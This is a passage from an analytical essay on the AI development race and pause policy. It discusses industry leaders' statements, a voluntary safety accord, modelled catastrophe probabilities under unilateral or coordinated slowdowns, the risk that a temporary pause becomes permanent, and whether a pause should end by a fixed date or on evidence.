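The usual objection to slowing down is that a rival will not stop. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If enforcement is the obstacle, that is a reason to look for a way to enforce an agreement, and it is a reason to race only if nobody can find one.

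In their letter of July 2026, the employees asked the government for help, which makes sense if no company can safely slow down alone. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. The first step is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed itself to doing. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as it can be verified.

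On September 29, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. But the accord is voluntary, includes no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. In his model, even if the accord led every company to raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies would race faster, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common limit on research would lower the probability to 4 percent.

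Gan also says that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail, because each company would gain by breaking it. This assumes that each company chooses one speed and never reacts to the others. If companies could see a violation quickly and respond, a pledge might hold under Fudenberg and Koh's conditions. The accord does little to help them do this, because it does not require companies to publish their audit results.

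In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In Gan's formula, this belief makes much of the long-run future part of the contested prize. The reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but Amodei denies that this is his strategy. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on others to copy them. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

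Critics distrust a company that proposes limits on a race it is leading. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. His suspicion is reasonable, since a rule that delays everyone equally would preserve the leader's advantage. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rule, but the rule would reduce the danger no matter who benefited. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that US legislation has largely stalled but might move once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

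An American law would not bind foreign rivals. If the nearest one is a year behind, American companies can together delay by about a year without losing the lead. Slower capability research alone would then lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. In Gan's single-company model, a 12-month pause lowered it to 15 percent when the freed compute went to safety research. A country with a short lead therefore has a lot to gain from a rule covering all its companies, provided the rule starts while the lead still exists and the companies use the time for safety.

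### What one company can do alone

Gan calculates what happens if one of the three companies slows down and the other two respond as they like:

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability if one company slows | If all three slow equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One company's restraint achieves a little over a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve as a common rule. In the top row, the probability falls by 18 percentage points, about 14 because the company's own research becomes safer and only about 4 because its rivals slow down. The rivals' reaction also depends on the prize. With three companies, if one shows slightly more restraint, the others slow down when Π is more than three times B and speed up when Π is less than that.

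The 14 points depend on the assumption that each company creates a separate share of the danger. If the danger comes only from the most advanced system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint by the leader greatly reduces the danger, but only until another company overtakes it, and restraint by a company that is behind has no direct effect.

Small steps involve little sacrifice in Gan's model, and Anthropic has begun to take some. It will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

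In Gan's baseline, a company that arrived six weeks late would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 74 percent, and its own chance of winning from 33 to 31 percent. For the company, these two effects almost exactly cancel out, because it is already racing so fast that going slightly faster would lose it as much as it gained. Its rivals benefit from both effects. But a company that slowed down by several years would almost certainly lose the prize, while its rivals still exposed it to most of the original risk.

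A company can do more by changing what its rivals expect. If it lets outside evaluators see its internal models, rivals have less reason to fear a hidden lead and can slow down too with less risk. It can also promise to slow down if the others do, which gives up nothing if they refuse. And it can commit to sharing its winnings, which leaves less of the prize to compete over, though only a binding commitment would reassure a rival that expected to lose.

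## Delays that never end

A permanent ban on superintelligence would forfeit the prize, much as a failed launch would. This complicates the argument that a larger prize justifies waiting, because a larger prize also makes it worse to wait forever. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire ends with a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban".

### How much risk of permanence is acceptable

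Suppose a launch today has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, this chance falls by a tenth each year, and humanity is considering a five-year pause. The prize loses 0.1 percent of its expected value each year, Binder's figure for background risk. Let x be the chance that the pause never ends.

After five years the catastrophe probability is 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or 5.9 percent, so a launch would succeed 94.1 percent of the time. The prize keeps 0.999⁵, or 99.5 percent, of its value. A pause that ends on schedule is therefore worth 0.9363V, compared with 0.9V for launching today. If a pause that never ends is worth nothing, pausing is better when

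(1 − x) × 0.9363V > 0.9V, or equivalently x < 1 − 0.9/0.9363 = 3.9 percent.

V cancels out, so the limit is the same however large the prize is. A longer or more productive pause would raise the limit, but never above the starting risk. Even a pause that removed all danger would only raise the chance of success from 90 percent to 100, and a 10 percent chance that the pause became permanent would cancel that gain.

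The next table gives the highest acceptable chance that a five-year pause becomes permanent, for other starting risks and kinds of prize. "None" means the pause isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to end.

| Catastrophe probability today | All perishable | Nine-tenths postponable | All postponable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | none | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 20% | none | 7.8% | 8.8% |
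| 50% | 20% | 28% | 29% |

Adding postponable value to the prize can still make a pause worthwhile when it would otherwise be a mistake. But if the starting risk is 10 percent and this pause has a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent, no amount of postponable value makes it worthwhile.

However, a permanent ban would still leave people with whatever future is possible without AI, so valuing it at zero is too harsh. If that future is worth S, the limit becomes 0.0363/(0.9363 − S/V). The limit is 8.3 percent if a future without AI would be half as good as one with it. If the AI prize grew tenfold while S stayed the same, the limit would fall to 4.1 percent. So a bigger prize can be a reason to accept less risk of a permanent ban, as well as less risk of a catastrophe.

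History is only a rough guide to how likely a pause is to become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past technology moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that later became indefinite legal bans. The first group includes the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The essay considers an indefinite AI pause somewhat plausible and warns that campaigning for a pause without a specified length could make an indefinite one more likely. There are too few precedents to tell whether the chance of permanence is 2 percent or 10 percent, and in the example the decision to pause depends on which it is.

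### How a pause could become permanent

A temporary ban might become permanent because people come to see the technology itself as shameful. Bostrom thinks this is less likely if officials impose the ban for practical reasons than if it results from a mass political movement against AI. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty banning the technology with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have helped make the transition safe.

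Strict enforcement could also make a delay permanent. If the leading developer pauses alone, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A national ban can last longer, and a tightly enforced worldwide ban leaves nowhere for development to continue. Competition makes a pause hard to start and hard to prolong, so an agreement strong enough to stop the race could also prevent the launch for good. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

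A pause could also last forever without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares the decision-makers to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. People often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a launch involves 5 units of immediate danger and 8 units of later benefit, and people give half weight to anything that isn't immediate. Launching today then seems worth (0.5 × 8) − 5 = −1, while launching next year seems worth 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 1.5. So they schedule the launch for next year, and when next year comes, they reschedule it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses how such a series of decisions can serve a person's own long-term concerns very badly.

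Even perfectly consistent decision-makers might never launch if they keep being replaced. Suppose a council's members are always healthy young adults. Their death rates are so low that in Bostrom's basic model they would accept no risk. Each of them may want a launch before reaching old age, but by then somebody younger has taken their seat. The delay would end if a launch also improved life. If it made life twice as good, the council would accept a risk of 0.34 percent. A risk that started at 10 percent and fell by a tenth each year would reach that level after 32 years.

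Bostrom expects competition to prevent such endless procrastination in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

### If a later generation can lift the ban

Unlike extinction, a hardened ban can be lifted, provided that no other disaster destroys the long-run future first. Let r be the yearly chance that people lift the ban, and b the yearly chance of such a disaster. The chance that they lift the ban in time is then r/(r + b).

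The table uses this to give the highest acceptable chance that the five-year pause hardens, given a starting risk of 10 percent. It assumes that safety research stops making progress once the pause has hardened.

| Average time until people lift the ban | Background risk of 0.1% a year | Background risk of 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 years | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| 100 years | 43% | 5.8% |
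| 20 years | 100% | 21% |

The reply is strong when background risk is low. Even if the pause were certain to harden into a ban, it would be better than launching today as long as the ban lasted less than about 40 years on average. At a background risk of 0.5 percent a year, a ban lasting a century on average is much closer in value to a permanent one. At 1 percent a year, the five-year pause wouldn't be worthwhile even if it ended on time.

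The reply also does little for people now alive. If 2.5 percent of them die each year and a ban has a 1 percent chance of ending each year, only 29 percent of them would live to see it end.

A ban is more likely to be lifted if it allows safety research, which can produce evidence that a launch has become safe enough. If the ban also stops that research, later generations may never have a good reason to lift it.

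### The wine that always improves

Suppose instead that waiting loses nothing and always makes a launch safer. The acceptable risk, L/(L + s), is then zero, and every launch date is worse than a later one. In the example, the chance of success is 90 percent today, 96.5 percent in ten years and 99.95 percent in fifty. The chance keeps rising as long as humanity waits, but humanity never gets the prize if it waits forever.

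The philosopher John Pollock described the same problem in 1983, asking when someone should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which "continues to get better forever" (quoted in Futility Closet, *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses a crueller version, in which a man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven. Every evening, before the man can collect his reward, God offers him the same deal again. He always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

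Arntzenius and colleagues argue that when every option is worse than some other, the options can be ranked, but there is no answer to which one a person should choose. If their value has an upper limit, though, a person can still choose an option very close to it. The chance of a successful launch can't exceed 100 percent, so humanity could pick a date at which very little risk remains and give up almost nothing by not waiting longer.

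Keeping to that date is harder. When year 50 arrives, launching in year 51 is slightly safer, so the original argument for waiting applies again. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern, in which each step in an infinite sequence seems reasonable but the whole sequence leads to a much worse result than the steps seemed to be approaching. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, perfectly rational people can come to ruin this way because they can't bind themselves to a plan, not because they reason badly. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence of standard decision theory. On either view, it helps to decide before a pause begins how it will end, provided later decision-makers can't easily change the rule.

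The economist Tjalling Koopmans found a similar paradox in models of saving. If the population grows steadily and everyone's welfare counts equally, a planner can always do more good by saving now and letting a larger population splurge later. Shiell (2005) explains in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* that the splurge never happens because delaying it further would always do more good. Shiell's solution is to rule out any plan in which consumption ever falls, which removes the incentive to save for a splurge. Rendall notes in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness* that economists often use the paradox to argue for discounting the future.

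Any steady background risk is enough to give a launch decision a best date, as Binder's stopping condition implies, so the decision avoids the paradox even without discounting. A fixed end to the future has much the same effect. *The Philanthropist's Paradox*, about a donor who can always do more good by investing for longer, notes that the eventual end of the universe would give the donor a reason to stop waiting. The next table shows how long humanity should wait if the risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

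| Share of the prize lost each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22 years |
| 0.01% | 44 years |
| One part in a million | 88 years |
| One part in a billion | 153 years |
| Nothing | no best date |

If safety progress is steady, each tenfold fall in the yearly loss adds only about 22 years to the best wait, so even a tiny loss keeps the wait fairly short. Suppose instead that the risk after t years were 10 percent divided by 1 + t, so that it halved in the first year but took nine years to reach 1 percent. The best wait would then be nine years if the yearly loss were 0.1 percent, and about 10,000 years if it were one part in a billion.

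### Ending a pause by date or by evidence

A pause with a fixed end date is harder to prolong by accident, but it ends on that date no matter how dangerous the technology still is. Suppose that after five years there is an 80 percent chance that the risk has fallen to 1 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it is still 25.5 percent. The average risk is 5.9 percent, as before, so launching on schedule would succeed 94.1 percent of the time.

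If tests could reliably tell the two cases apart, humanity could launch at once in the safe case and wait ten more years in the dangerous one. If the risk still fell by 10 percent a year, it would drop to 8.9 percent in the dangerous case. The overall chance of success would be 97.2 percent, after allowing for background risk during the extra decade. The evidence-based rule is therefore better unless the extra wait has more than a 17 percent chance of becoming permanent.

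A calendar date is also hard to choose in advance. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause that produces no safety knowledge has to start before about month 13 to be useful. If the dangerous period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the pause could start as late as month 30. Lawmakers who fixed the month without knowing the speed of development could easily get it wrong.

Rules based on evidence can fail too. Bostrom thinks a law that allows a launch once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that it could be difficult to write precise enough standards. Stricter standards also take longer to meet. From a starting risk of 10 percent, it takes 22 years to meet a standard of 1 percent and 44 years to meet a standard of 0.1 percent. A rule that required proof of zero risk would amount to a permanent ban.

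Even a sensible standard can become a permanent ban if research stalls before meeting it. Suppose the standard is a 1 percent risk, but progress slows when the risk is 3 percent, and the risk then falls by only 2 percent of its value each year. For a wholly postponable prize, the acceptable risk would then be 4.7 percent, so humanity should launch. Under the 1 percent standard, it would have to wait another 54 years, or forever if progress stopped completely.

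A better rule would therefore depend on both how high the risk is and how fast it is falling. For example, a pause could expire on a set date unless independent evaluators found that the risk was still too high and that further research was likely to reduce it enough to justify the wait. The second condition matters because a launch can still be dangerous even when further delay would bring no benefit.
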